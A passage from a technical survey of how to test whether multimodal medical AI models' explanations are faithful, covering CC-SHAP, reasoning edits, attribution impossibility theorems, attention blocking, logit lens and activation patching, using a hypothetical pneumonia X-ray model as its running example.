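*c*ⱼ = (1/*K*) Σₖ (φⱼₖ / Σᵢ |φᵢₖ|)

where φⱼₖ is the part's Shapley value for token *k*. Doing the same for the explanation gives *e*ⱼ. CC-SHAP is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*e*ⱼ / (√Σⱼ *c*ⱼ² × √Σⱼ *e*ⱼ²)

CC-SHAP is 1 if the inputs contribute in the same proportions to both the answer and the explanation, 0 if the contributions are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose the hazy patch, the letters and the fever contribute 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to "pneumonia", but 0.7, 0 and 0.3 to the explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.16, and comparing the two sets of contributions shows that the letters cause most of the mismatch.

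Computing the measure's Shapley values involves hiding parts of the input, so the result depends on the reference, even though Parcalabescu and Frank describe the measure as free of input edits. The measure also requires the probabilities of chosen tokens.

In their 2024 paper, Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to the four vision-language models whose text shares they had measured. They used 100 questions from VQA and sets of 100 examples in which a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect caption:

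| Model | VQA, explanation after answer | VQA, reasoning before answer | Captions, explanation after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.22 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The scores are low partly because the image plays a greater role in explanations than in answers. On VQA, BakLLaVA's text share was 24 percentage points lower for explanations than for answers, while mPLUG-Owl3's barely changed. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than text models, but the comparison is rough because the text models did different tasks.

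Low scores may also come from the method. Every token of the explanation counts equally, including words such as "the" and "because", which may depend on different inputs from the diagnosis. Sampling errors may also lower the scores, because if the errors for the answer and the explanation are independent, they pull the cosine towards zero. Averaging over 100 questions doesn't correct this. An analyst could measure the effect by estimating the contributions to the same answer twice and comparing the two lists. If the score for that comparison were well below 1, sampling alone would be the cause.

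A high score can also be misleading, because the formula doesn't account for the explanation's content. If the model bases both its answer and its sentence about a hazy patch on the letters, CC-SHAP is close to 1 even though the explanation is false. The analyst therefore has to check whether the regions that contributed are the ones named in the explanation.

### Editing the printed reasoning

If an interface lets the analyst supply reasoning for the model to continue from, she can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with text models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with dots, rewording it or adding a mistake. If the answer depends on the reasoning, adding a mistake should often change the answer, but rewording should not.

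Parcalabescu and Frank ran these tests on three of their vision-language models. On VQA, every model scored 100% when they shortened the reasoning, added mistakes to it or replaced it with dots, and 0% when they reworded it. This is probably because the models answered in free text, and almost any edit changed the wording of the answer. A changed answer counts as a pass in the first three tests and as a failure in the rewording test.

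The multiple-choice results are more informative because the wording of the answers doesn't matter there. On one set of captions, adding a mistake to the reasoning changed 23%, 36% and 38% of the three models' answers, and rewording it changed 23%, 36% and 37%. Because harmless rewording changed answers about as often as a mistake did, a changed answer after a mistake is weak evidence that a model used what the reasoning said.

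*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) changes clinical details in a medical model's own reasoning and returns the edited text to the model. An answer that follows the edit is hard to interpret, because it may depend on the reasoning or the model may simply defer to any text that looks authoritative. Of the details changed, the side of the body affected the answers least, so a model might keep its answer even if the reasoning moved the hazy patch to the other lung.

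Some newer models include pieces of the image in their reasoning. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the visual and textual steps separately and concluded that the visual steps were unfaithful. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for including visual steps, whether or not the steps are correct.

### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

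Models can describe images that nobody supplied, as the experiments by Asadi and colleagues show, so a detailed description of an X-ray is not good evidence that the model used the image. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common overall. The descriptions in the models' reasoning were not noticeably different from those written with real images.

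*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes a reason why models answer questions even when the image is missing. During training, using the image reduces a model's error only to the extent that the image gives information about the answer that the question doesn't. If it gives very little, a model that ignores images does almost as well as one that uses them. When the image is missing, such a model responds with whatever its training data makes likely for that question.

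Similar text can appear when the image is present. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested medical models with different image content and recorded whether the answer changed. Among responses that made claims about the image, the answer stayed the same in up to 60.9%, depending on the model. When the answer stayed the same, the visual details in the response weren't necessary for it, though this doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

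The hospital can run a simple version of this check by asking the model for the same explanation without giving it the X-ray. If the model still describes a hazy patch low in the right lung, its original description is poor evidence that it used the image.

### What a pass leaves unproved

The hospital's model might mention every planted cue, respond correctly when the cited evidence is removed and get a high CC-SHAP score. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such results would establish only self-consistency. Consistency with the model's behaviour is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, because separate parts of the network could produce the answer and the explanation. They also found that results varied between tests, with the text model LLaMA 2-7B passing between 1% and 65% of the time on one task.

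Their conclusion depends on their definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the model's internal reasoning process. No test of outputs can confirm such a match, and they add that even with access to the internals, it is unclear how close the match would have to be. If an explanation only has to match what the output depends on, these tests provide evidence, but only about the edits that someone tried. For example, a model that always admits to following a written hint may still never mention the letters.

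An analyst can make the explanation easier to test by asking for a prediction. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) compares models' behaviour with rules the models stated, and reports that the models don't follow those rules. The hospital could ask its model whether covering the letters would change the diagnosis, and then cover them. A correct prediction would be better evidence than the model's general claim that it used the lungs. But a yes-or-no prediction can be right by luck, so the hospital would need to repeat the test on many patients.

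### When an unfaithful explanation is still useful

An explanation can help a doctor even if it doesn't match what caused the model's answer. If the model points to haze low in the right lung, she can look there. If she sees the haze, she has evidence for pneumonia that doesn't depend on how the model reached its diagnosis.

*Journey Before Destination* (2025) applies a similar check to a model's written reasoning by comparing each claim about the image with the image itself, whether or not the final answer is correct. The researchers call this accuracy "visual faithfulness", although a claim can be true of the image without having affected the answer. They found that visual faithfulness and correct answers don't always occur together. For example, a model can describe an image correctly and still reach the wrong answer through faulty reasoning.

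Checking the claims is probably enough for a doctor who only needs to decide how to treat this patient, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to keep using the model. If the letters caused the diagnosis, the model could still raise a false alarm for the next patient whose X-ray comes from a portable machine, even if its remark about haze was true. The check also requires someone who can read an X-ray, so a patient who receives the same explanation can't tell whether the haze is there.

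## What input-output evidence can establish

Before the hospital decides whether to keep using its model, it needs to know which conclusions its tests support. Queries can support five kinds of claim about a decision, shown here with invented findings:

| Claim | Test | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on this part | Replace the part and keep the rest | Deleting "fever" lowered the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.95 to 0.80 |
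| This part suffices | Keep the part and replace the rest | With only the hazy patch visible and a blank note, the answer was still "pneumonia" |
| This part is needed | Replace the part in several ways | Grey, blurred and clear-lung versions of the patch all changed the answer |
| The modalities interact | Score all four combinations of original and reference | Deleting "fever" lowered the log-odds by 1.6 with this X-ray but by 0.2 with a clear one |
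| This edit changes the answer | Query the edited input | Painting clear lung over the patch gave "no acute finding" |

Each claim holds for the inputs tested and the reference used. "The patch suffices" means the patch was enough with a grey background and a blank note. The same patch might not be enough if it were surrounded by another patient's healthy lungs.

The claims also differ in how much evidence they need. One edit can show that the output depends on a part, provided that the edit changes only that part and the score changes by more than sampling noise can explain. To show that the output never depends on the part, the analyst would have to try every possible edit. A single failed test refutes a general claim that a part is sufficient or needed, but passed tests, however many, support the claim only for the replacements the analyst tried.

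A single interaction value clearly different from zero is also enough to show that the modalities interact on the score scale used, because a purely additive model gives zero for every choice of references. A single zero, however, doesn't show that the model is additive.

A claim about a specific edit is the narrowest and the easiest to check. In an example from Hasić and colleagues, a classifier answered "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) although the report ruled it out. Removing a feature related to a tube in the image changed the answer to "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). This establishes that the edit changed that answer, but not that the classifier looks for tubes whenever it diagnoses a collapsed lung.

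### Two programs with the same outputs

None of the five claims is about the steps a model uses to compute its answer, and even querying it on every possible input can't reveal those steps. For example, a hypothetical mismatch detector might be a small program that checks whether a patient's X-ray and note agree. Its input *x* is 1 if the X-ray shows disease and 0 otherwise, and its input *y* is 1 if the note records disease and 0 otherwise. The detector outputs 1 (yes) when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

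One programmer writes the function as arithmetic, *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, and another writes it as logic, "either, but not both". The logic program checks whether at least one record shows disease, then whether both do, and returns yes only if the first check succeeds and the second fails.

| X-ray | Note | Arithmetic program | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
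| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic program multiplies and subtracts, and the logic program does neither. But their outputs are identical, so an analyst with only query access can't tell which one is running. Any query-only method receives the same numbers from both programs, so it must explain them the same way, apart from any randomness in the method itself.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this property implementation invariance and lists exact Shapley values among the methods that have it, because these values depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. The property is a strength if the hospital wants to know which records the answer depends on, since the two programs should then get the same explanation. If the hospital wants to know how each program reaches the answer, the explanation is incomplete for both.

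### When both Shapley values are zero

The detector also shows how a summary of the outputs can lose information. Suppose both records report disease, so the detector outputs no. Changing either record alone would change the output to yes, so the output depends on both.

With "no disease" as the reference for each record, the score is 0 with both originals, 1 with only the original X-ray, 1 with only the original note and 0 with neither. The three-way split gives

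X-ray effect = 1 − 0 = 1

note effect = 1 − 0 = 1

interaction = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two records, so each gets 1 − 1 = 0. The record that the analyst restores first raises the score by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so each record's average change over the two orders is 0.

Someone who saw only the two Shapley values of 0 might conclude that the detector's output doesn't depend on its inputs, since a program that always outputs no would have the same values. Of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of the two records, eight output no when both records indicate disease. Among those eight, only the mismatch detector and the program that always outputs no have Shapley values of 0 and 0. One query with a mismatched pair would tell them apart, and so would the detector's interaction of −2.

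The zeros also depend on the reference. If the analyst uses all four combinations of records as references and averages the results, each Shapley value for the same detector is −0.25 and the interaction is −0.5. These values at least show that the detector's output isn't always no.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) analyses similar problems with inputs that vary continuously, such as a patient's temperature. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency property of Shapley values, measured from the average score over the references. Linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but integrated gradients requires access to the model's gradients.

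The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Bilodeau and colleagues consider an analyst who uses the attribution to infer how the model behaves near the input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score or whether the feature has no effect in that range. They prove that, for such questions, an inference from a complete and linear attribution can be no better than a random guess.

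Suppose a model scores pneumonia from temperature alone. For a patient at 39.0 °C the score is 0.9, and the average over the reference patients is 0.5. Completeness alone then fixes the attribution at 0.4, the difference between the two. But the score might keep rising above 39.0 °C, or it might peak there and fall. As long as the average stays at 0.5, the attribution is 0.4 in both cases, so the analyst can't infer from it how a slightly higher temperature would change the score. For a model that adds separate functions of several inputs, SHAP computes each input's attribution in the same way.

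The theorems are about the worst case. They show only that SHAP values carry no guarantee about local behaviour unless the analyst knows more about the model, not that SHAP is usually wrong about the models people train. If she knew that the score was a straight line and that the reference patients averaged 37.0 °C, she could divide 0.4 by the two-degree difference and get a slope of 0.2 per degree.

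A more direct solution is to choose a narrower question and query the model about it. Checking whether the score is higher at 39.5 °C than at 39.0 °C takes two queries and no attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a finite number of repeated queries aimed at a defined question comes with a guarantee.

The same approach works for a range of edits. If the analyst draws 59 temperatures at random between 39.0 and 40.0 °C and none of them lowers the score, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the temperatures in that range lower it.

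### Later replies to the theorems

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), in a revision that responds to the theorems, argues that the problem already arises with much simpler functions. It presents its own proofs that attributions to single features fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. The mismatch detector fits this argument because its formula has a term for the X-ray, a term for the note and a term for the pair, so an explanation with a separate number for the pair describes it exactly. But giving every group of image regions its own number would take as many queries as scoring every combination of them.

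*Sum-of-Parts* also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results without a way forward. That is unfair, because their result on direct queries is a way forward.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem with correlated features. It proves that no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank the same features differently. In a simulation, two correlated features with equal effects switched order almost half the time. Haze and fever often occur together, so the hospital shouldn't expect a stable answer about which matters more for models of this kind in general. It can still measure how its own fixed model responds when one of them changes.

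Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what a user already knows. They start with all the functions the model could be and keep those that give the observed answer for a given input. They then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels.

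The count of functions for the detector follows the same idea. Of the 16 possible functions, eight remained after seeing "no", two after the Shapley values, and one after the three-way split. Narrowing them to one was possible only because there were just 16 to begin with. For larger classes, Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactuals aren't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP values aren't informative if it could be any decision tree.

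One example for gradients is a straight line with tiny, steep wiggles. The gradient at a single point depends on the wiggle there and gives almost no information about the line. If the wiggles are ruled out in advance, the same gradient determines the whole line. Similarly, SHAP becomes informative for shallow decision trees, and counterfactuals do when there is a limit on how fast the score can change. A developer could also make an explanation informative by certifying that it holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

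Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such assurances, current local explanations are "meaningless", and they doubt that these explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. Their conclusion is too strong for counterfactuals, because their measure concerns what an explanation reveals about the whole function, while a patient usually asks about one decision. The effect of adding "high fever" to her note is a fact about that decision, even if we can infer little from it about other patients. Their criticism is stronger when a hospital uses the same result to claim that its model generally treats fever properly.

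### From tested inputs to untested ones

The two versions of the detector agree on all four possible inputs, so there is nothing left to test, but this doesn't guarantee that they would agree on new kinds of input. Suppose the hospital later replaces the yes-or-no records with degrees of certainty, and both the X-ray and the note report disease with a value of 0.6. The arithmetic program returns 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.72 = 0.48. If the logic program rounds each record to 1 first, it returns 0.

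A real multimodal model accepts far more images and texts than anyone could test, so every general claim about it needs an assumption about untested inputs. One such assumption is a limit on how fast the model's score can change as the input changes. Suppose a model with two possible answers gives "pneumonia" log-odds of 3.0, and changing the patient's temperature by one degree can never move the log-odds by more than 0.5. A single query then shows that changing the temperature by less than six degrees, with everything else fixed, cannot reverse the answer.

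Queries alone can't confirm the limit. If the analyst finds two temperatures one degree apart whose log-odds differ by 0.8, she has disproved it. If she finds no such pair, the log-odds may still change more steeply between the temperatures she tried. The developer might be able to prove a limit from the weights, though for a large model that limit could be too loose to be useful.

The same gap affects counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the inputs closest to the original that change the model's answer, from weak ones, which are any inputs that change it. A strong counterfactual guarantees that no smaller edit changes the answer, but in practice search programs return weak ones. So if CMA finds that removing the letters changes the diagnosis, a smaller edit that it didn't try might also change it.

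Explanations received from someone else are harder to check. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors or groups of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, which can become very large when inputs have many dimensions. Each local explanation covers only a small neighbourhood of inputs, and two patients' X-rays will rarely fall in the same one. An auditor who can choose her own inputs can check a single decision more easily, because she can make all her queries close to that decision's input.

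### Models that respond differently to altered inputs

A model may treat other altered inputs besides grey squares differently from real ones. When it does, an accurate measurement can support a false conclusion about real patients.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct an extreme case in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. All the data points lie on a ring, and the model's output varies with both coordinates, yet the SHAP value of one coordinate is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP combines coordinates from different data points, which produces points off the ring, and the researchers chose the model's outputs there so that the contributions cancel. An analyst who averaged the SHAP values over all the data would discard a coordinate that the model uses.

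Their remedy is to shuffle each feature separately across the dataset and compute SHAP values for the shuffled data. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible recombination, the feature has no effect on the model's output for any of those inputs. They also prove that if a feature's average SHAP value for the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has little effect, even if the values are poor KernelSHAP estimates.

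The mismatch detector shows why shuffling helps. If every patient's X-ray and note agree, and the reference is "no disease", all the Shapley values are zero. Pairing X-rays with other patients' notes creates mismatches, and an X-ray that shows disease gets a value of 1 when it is paired with a note that records no disease. For real images, the hospital would have to shuffle whole X-rays, since shuffling single pixels would produce noise. The theorems concern features that are single numbers, so they don't directly guarantee the result for whole images.

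These examples are artificial, but a vendor may have a reason to build something similar. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can mislead explanation methods that alter inputs. The hospital can partly protect itself by comparing altered inputs with real ones. If covering the letters lowers the probability of "pneumonia", X-rays that never had letters should also receive lower probabilities than otherwise similar X-rays that have them. Agreement between the two comparisons would be better evidence than either alone, although patients whose X-rays have the letters may also be more ill.

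### Dependence in the model and in the world

A finding can be correct about the model but wrong about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which help a model predict the outcome despite having no statistical association with it. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can all assign importance to these variables.

Suppose the brightness of a patch on an X-ray is the sum of the haze and the machine's exposure setting, and the setting has nothing to do with who is ill. A good model would subtract the exposure from the brightness to recover the haze, so changing the exposure alone would change its score. An explanation that reports this is faithful to the model, but a doctor would be mistaken to read it as evidence that exposure is a sign of pneumonia.

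### Does dependence explain a decision?

Philosophers of science have a well-developed case for treating this kind of dependence as causal explanation. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), argues that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while other relevant variables are held fixed. On this view, a causal explanation lets people answer "what if things had been different?" and doesn't need to describe the steps in between.

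An intervention in Woodward's sense must affect the outcome only through the variable under study. Painting clear lung over the hazy patch qualifies if it removes the haze and changes nothing else. If the painting also moves the edge of the heart, or leaves a visual artefact that the model responds to, the change in the answer can't be attributed to the haze. The controls for strange inputs described earlier therefore also test whether an edit is a proper intervention.

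When both records report disease, changing either the X-ray or the note while holding the other fixed turns the detector's "no" into "yes". On Woodward's account, both are therefore causes of its answer, whatever their Shapley values. If the evidence is redundant, so that the X-ray and the note are each enough for "pneumonia", changing only one has no effect. The analyst can instead hold the note at "no symptoms" and see whether changing the X-ray changes the answer. Woodward's account allows this test even though the note didn't actually say "no symptoms".

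Mechanist philosophers would object that this leaves out the explanation they want. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that scientists in fields such as neuroscience often explain a phenomenon by describing the parts and activities that produce it and how they are organised. On this view, the table of the detector's outputs describes what needs explaining. The arithmetic program and the logic program would need different explanations because they produce their answers through different steps.

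Researchers also identify the working parts of a mechanism by intervening on them, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. An analyst who switched off the multiplication in the arithmetic program would be asking the same kind of what-if question about an internal part. Tests inside the model can answer more of these questions than input-output tests, which cover only the inputs, though several circuits may fit the same behaviour.

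For the patient who asks why the model answered "pneumonia" instead of "no acute finding", a clean edit that changes the answer is a causal explanation in Woodward's sense, but only for that contrast and under the conditions of the test. A developer who has to change the model needs to know more, because she can't determine from the outputs alone which change to make. For example, to make the detector output yes whenever at least one record reports disease, she would replace 2*xy* with *xy* if it runs the arithmetic program, or delete the check for both records if it runs the logic program.

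## Comparison with analyses of neurons, layers and circuits

A developer who has the weights can investigate steps that can't be determined from a model's outputs alone. She can record values inside the network while it processes an X-ray and a note, or change some of those values before the network produces its answer. She could see at once whether a program as small as the mismatch detector multiplies, but in a network with billions of parameters she first has to decide which parts to examine.

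Most of this research concerns models that answer in text. The language model in such a system keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token of its input. The image patches usually come first, followed by the words of the prompt. Each layer *l* adds two terms to the hidden state *h* at a position:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *f*ₗ

The network computes *f* from that position alone. The term *a* is the output of attention, the only operation that brings in information from other positions. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the hidden state at the last position, so information about the hazy patch must reach that position through attention, either directly or by way of the words of the prompt.

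### Attention maps and gradient maps

When an attention layer updates a position, each of its heads gives that position and all earlier ones weights that add up to 1. An attention map shows these weights over the image. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) measures how much attention goes to the image as a model writes each word, and treats a higher value as a greater contribution from the image. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) interprets attention weights in the same way.

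This interpretation isn't reliable, because a head passes on each position's weight multiplied by its content. Suppose an empty corner has a weight of 0.6 and content of 0.1, while the hazy patch has a weight of 0.2 and content of 2. The corner contributes 0.06 and the patch 0.40, but the map shows the corner as three times as important. In later layers, the hidden state at the corner may also contain information from elsewhere in the image.

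Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) found in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* that a few uninformative patches with very high weights dominated the attention maps of two models, BLIP and LLaVA. They didn't remove those patches to see whether the answers changed. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They replaced image tokens that had unusually large values, which earlier research had linked to such outlier patches. LLaVA-1.5 then missed at most 5% of the objects it had previously identified. However, they replaced only three tokens per image on average, and replacing five random ones made just as little difference. Lin and colleagues advise against equating attention with explanation, but consider it useful for diagnosing errors and forming hypotheses.

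Neo and colleagues also compared a gradient method, integrated gradients, with simply knowing where an object was. They replaced selected image tokens with an average token just before the language model received them, and counted how many correct identifications became wrong:

| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Descriptions | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object and its neighbours (33 on average) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
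| The 40 ranked highest by integrated gradients | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 40 random tokens | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The gradient method found tokens that mattered but missed some of the most important ones. EAGLE's region search also did better than gradient methods, though on tests similar to the objective it optimizes.

The percentages in the first two columns are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from about 40 images, although the filtered dataset had 4,318. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave the same order. The filtering also favoured the result, because Neo and colleagues kept only images in which the model stopped recognising the object once they had covered it with noise. This excluded images where the surroundings were enough to identify the object.

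### Reading hidden states as words

At the end of the network, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix *E* and converts the result into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer:

*p*ₗ = softmax(*E* *h*ₗ)

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tracked the probability of the correct answer at the last position of LLaVA-1.5-13B. In the middle layers, the probability of the answer starting with a lower-case letter rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. In later layers, the capitalised version replaced it. The answer therefore seems to form about halfway through the model, with some of the remaining layers changing its capitalisation.

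The lens also works at image positions, even though nobody trained these models to predict words there. Neo and colleagues found that 23.7% of an object's patches decoded to the object's name in LLaVA-1.5, and 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. They used the best layer for each image, which raises both figures. Some patches decoded to finer details, such as the diamond pattern on a sweater.

The lens's output depends on how the researcher prepares the hidden states. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the lens decoded image patches as commas and words such as "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, it decoded the same patches as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

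A researcher may also find information inside a model that the model doesn't use. In one image of apples, Neo and colleagues found numbers at background positions that seemed to give the count. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared. Linear probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property in the hidden states, can also detect information that the model doesn't use, and they require labelled examples.

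Sparse autoencoders don't require labels. Each feature they learn is a direction *d*ᵢ, and the few active ones add up to roughly the original hidden state:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, with most *s*ᵢ equal to zero

A developer might find that one *s*ᵢ is high only for X-rays with letters in the corner. To test whether the diagnosis depends on this feature, she could set *s*ᵢ to zero and run the remaining layers. Her name for the feature could still be wrong, and the sum may omit part of the hidden state that the model uses.

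### Blocking attention

To test whether information travels along a particular route, a researcher can block it. She sets the attention scores from one group of positions to another to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Zhang and colleagues did this in LLaVA-1.5-13B, for nine neighbouring layers at a time. They used six types of question about photographs, with about 920 examples of each, and measured the relative change in the answer's probability:

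change = (*p*(after) − *p*(before)) / *p*(before)

Blocking the direct route from the image to the last position had little effect on most question types. Blocking the route from the question to the last position lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Preventing the question's positions from receiving information from the image had the largest effect. This lowered the probability by about 60% on average in roughly the first five layers, and caused a second drop of about 21% around the tenth layer for four of the six question types.

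They then blocked the patches containing the objects in question separately from the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the relevant ones caused most of the second. They conclude that the model first transfers general information about the image to the question's words, and then the details needed. The other patches usually far outnumber the relevant ones, so blocking them cuts many more connections, which may explain part of the first drop.

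Neo and colleagues got a somewhat different result on LLaVA-1.5, using 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?". When they blocked the direct route from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position in every layer, performance fell to 67% of its original level. They conclude that the model extracts information directly from the object's tokens. But the remaining performance suggests that much of the information probably took another route, and they didn't test the route through the question. Zhang and colleagues also found a slight direct effect for open questions about attributes. The balance between the two routes may therefore depend on the question.

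More recent work has found the indirect route in other models. In *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), blocking video and audio from the question in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B caused large drops, but blocking them from the last position caused almost none.

Blocking some of a head's attention weights raises the others, because the weights must still add up to 1. If a head gives 0.5 to the image, 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to the last position, blocking the image raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The model never encountered these altered weights in training, so its answer may change because the head now passes on too much from the question or the last position. Covering part of an X-ray with a grey square creates similar doubt, since the answer may change because of the square itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

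### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a value from one run of the model into another. Suppose a developer runs the hospital's model on a hazy X-ray and records its activations. She then runs it on a clear X-ray with the same note, but inserts one of the recorded activations. If "pneumonia" becomes more likely, that activation carries some of the difference between the two X-rays:

restored probability = *p*(patched run) − *p*(clear X-ray)

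Golovanevsky and colleagues paired images that differed in one labelled concept, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass. To change the text, they replaced both answer options in the question with wrong ones from another example. They then patched single attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In BLIP, the effect on the difference between the answers' logits was up to 20% when they changed the image, but only 6% when they changed the text. They suggest that BLIP relies more on the image. In LLaVA, the effects were similar for image and text changes.

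The BLIP comparison assumes that the two changes were equally strong, but exchanging a puppy for a goat may not be as large a change as exchanging two words. Shares computed from inputs and outputs likewise depend on the choice of references.

The choice of the second image also affects which components seem important. When Golovanevsky and colleagues used image pairs, the middle layers of BLIP stood out, but when they added random noise to the image instead, only the last layer did. They judge the noise unreliable, partly because earlier studies had found middle layers important. That argument is a little circular. Better support comes from edited images from Stable Diffusion, which gave nearly the same pattern as the pairs.

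Three attention heads in BLIP had large effects across tasks. The researchers call one an object detector because its attention map highlights the object that a word names. Patching shows that this head affects the output, but the description of it as an object detector comes from the attention map, and the researchers acknowledge that attention isn't necessarily a faithful explanation.

Changing one component at a time also misses components that can replace each other. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off single heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B made no significant difference for most images, and concludes that many heads share the work. Testing every pair of the model's 1,024 heads would take 523,776 runs per image. Input tests have the same problem when either the X-ray or the note is enough to produce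 the decision, because removing only one of them leaves the decision unchanged.

### Circuits for the same task in images and text

Early in 2025, Lin and colleagues described finding circuits (small groups of components responsible for one task) in multimodal models as an open problem. Later that year, in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues compared the circuits that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for image and text versions of five tasks. One task was to count the bananas in either a picture or a list of words.

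Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate the effect of each one. They kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of all the others with values from a prompt that had a different answer. If *D* is the difference between the logits of the right answer and that other answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

*F* = (*D*(circuit only) − *D*(nothing intact)) / (*D*(full model) − *D*(nothing intact))

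They accepted the smallest circuit above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

The image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer between the two circuits had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the parts that process the picture or the list lowered it to the level of random components. The model therefore processes pictures and lists differently, but uses interchangeable components for the rest of the task.

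Each successful exchange also produces a second circuit for the same behaviour, so a faithful circuit isn't necessarily the only one. Méloux and colleagues showed this more thoroughly in 2025 by listing every candidate circuit in small networks trained on simple logical functions. Many circuits reproduced the same outputs, and some allowed several interpretations. A developer who finds a circuit for "pneumonia" that leaves out the letters in the corner can't rule out that the model uses them, because another circuit might include them.

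### Does the answer come from the image or the text?

Parcalabescu and Frank used only the inputs and outputs of LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and measured a text share of 89% on questions about photographs. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention inside what appears to be the same model, under the name LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B. They report findings similar to those for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where the last position received its information mainly from the question and hardly any directly from the image.

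Neither result shows that the answer comes from the text. The blocking experiments show that the question's positions had already received information from the image, and that the answer became much less likely without that information. The image therefore influenced the answer through the question's words. The text share is high partly because it counts the question as text.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes a related change in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across six tasks, image-specific information declined in the later layers, while language-specific information rose sharply and dominated the last layer. "Language" here refers to where the information is stored, even if it came from a picture. A developer who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the X-ray. Replacing the X-ray and querying the model again would show her mistake.

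Input-output analysis and internal analysis complement each other better when the image and the text support different answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B an image, a conflicting text and an instruction that specified which source to use. The output alone shows which source the model followed. To find where it chose, they blocked attention in three layers at a time. Blocking the direct routes from the image or text to the answer had little effect. Blocking the routes to the instruction made the model much less likely to follow it. The effect came from the words that named the modality, since blocking the routes to nearby words about the answer's format changed little.

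They then applied the logit lens to the instruction's positions and checked whether the right answer scored higher than the competing one. It did in about half of the cases in the early layers, as expected by chance, and in more than 95% in deep layers. This suggests that the model first collects both answers and chooses between them later. The figures come mainly from examples in which the model followed the instruction, so they provide less evidence about how it fails.

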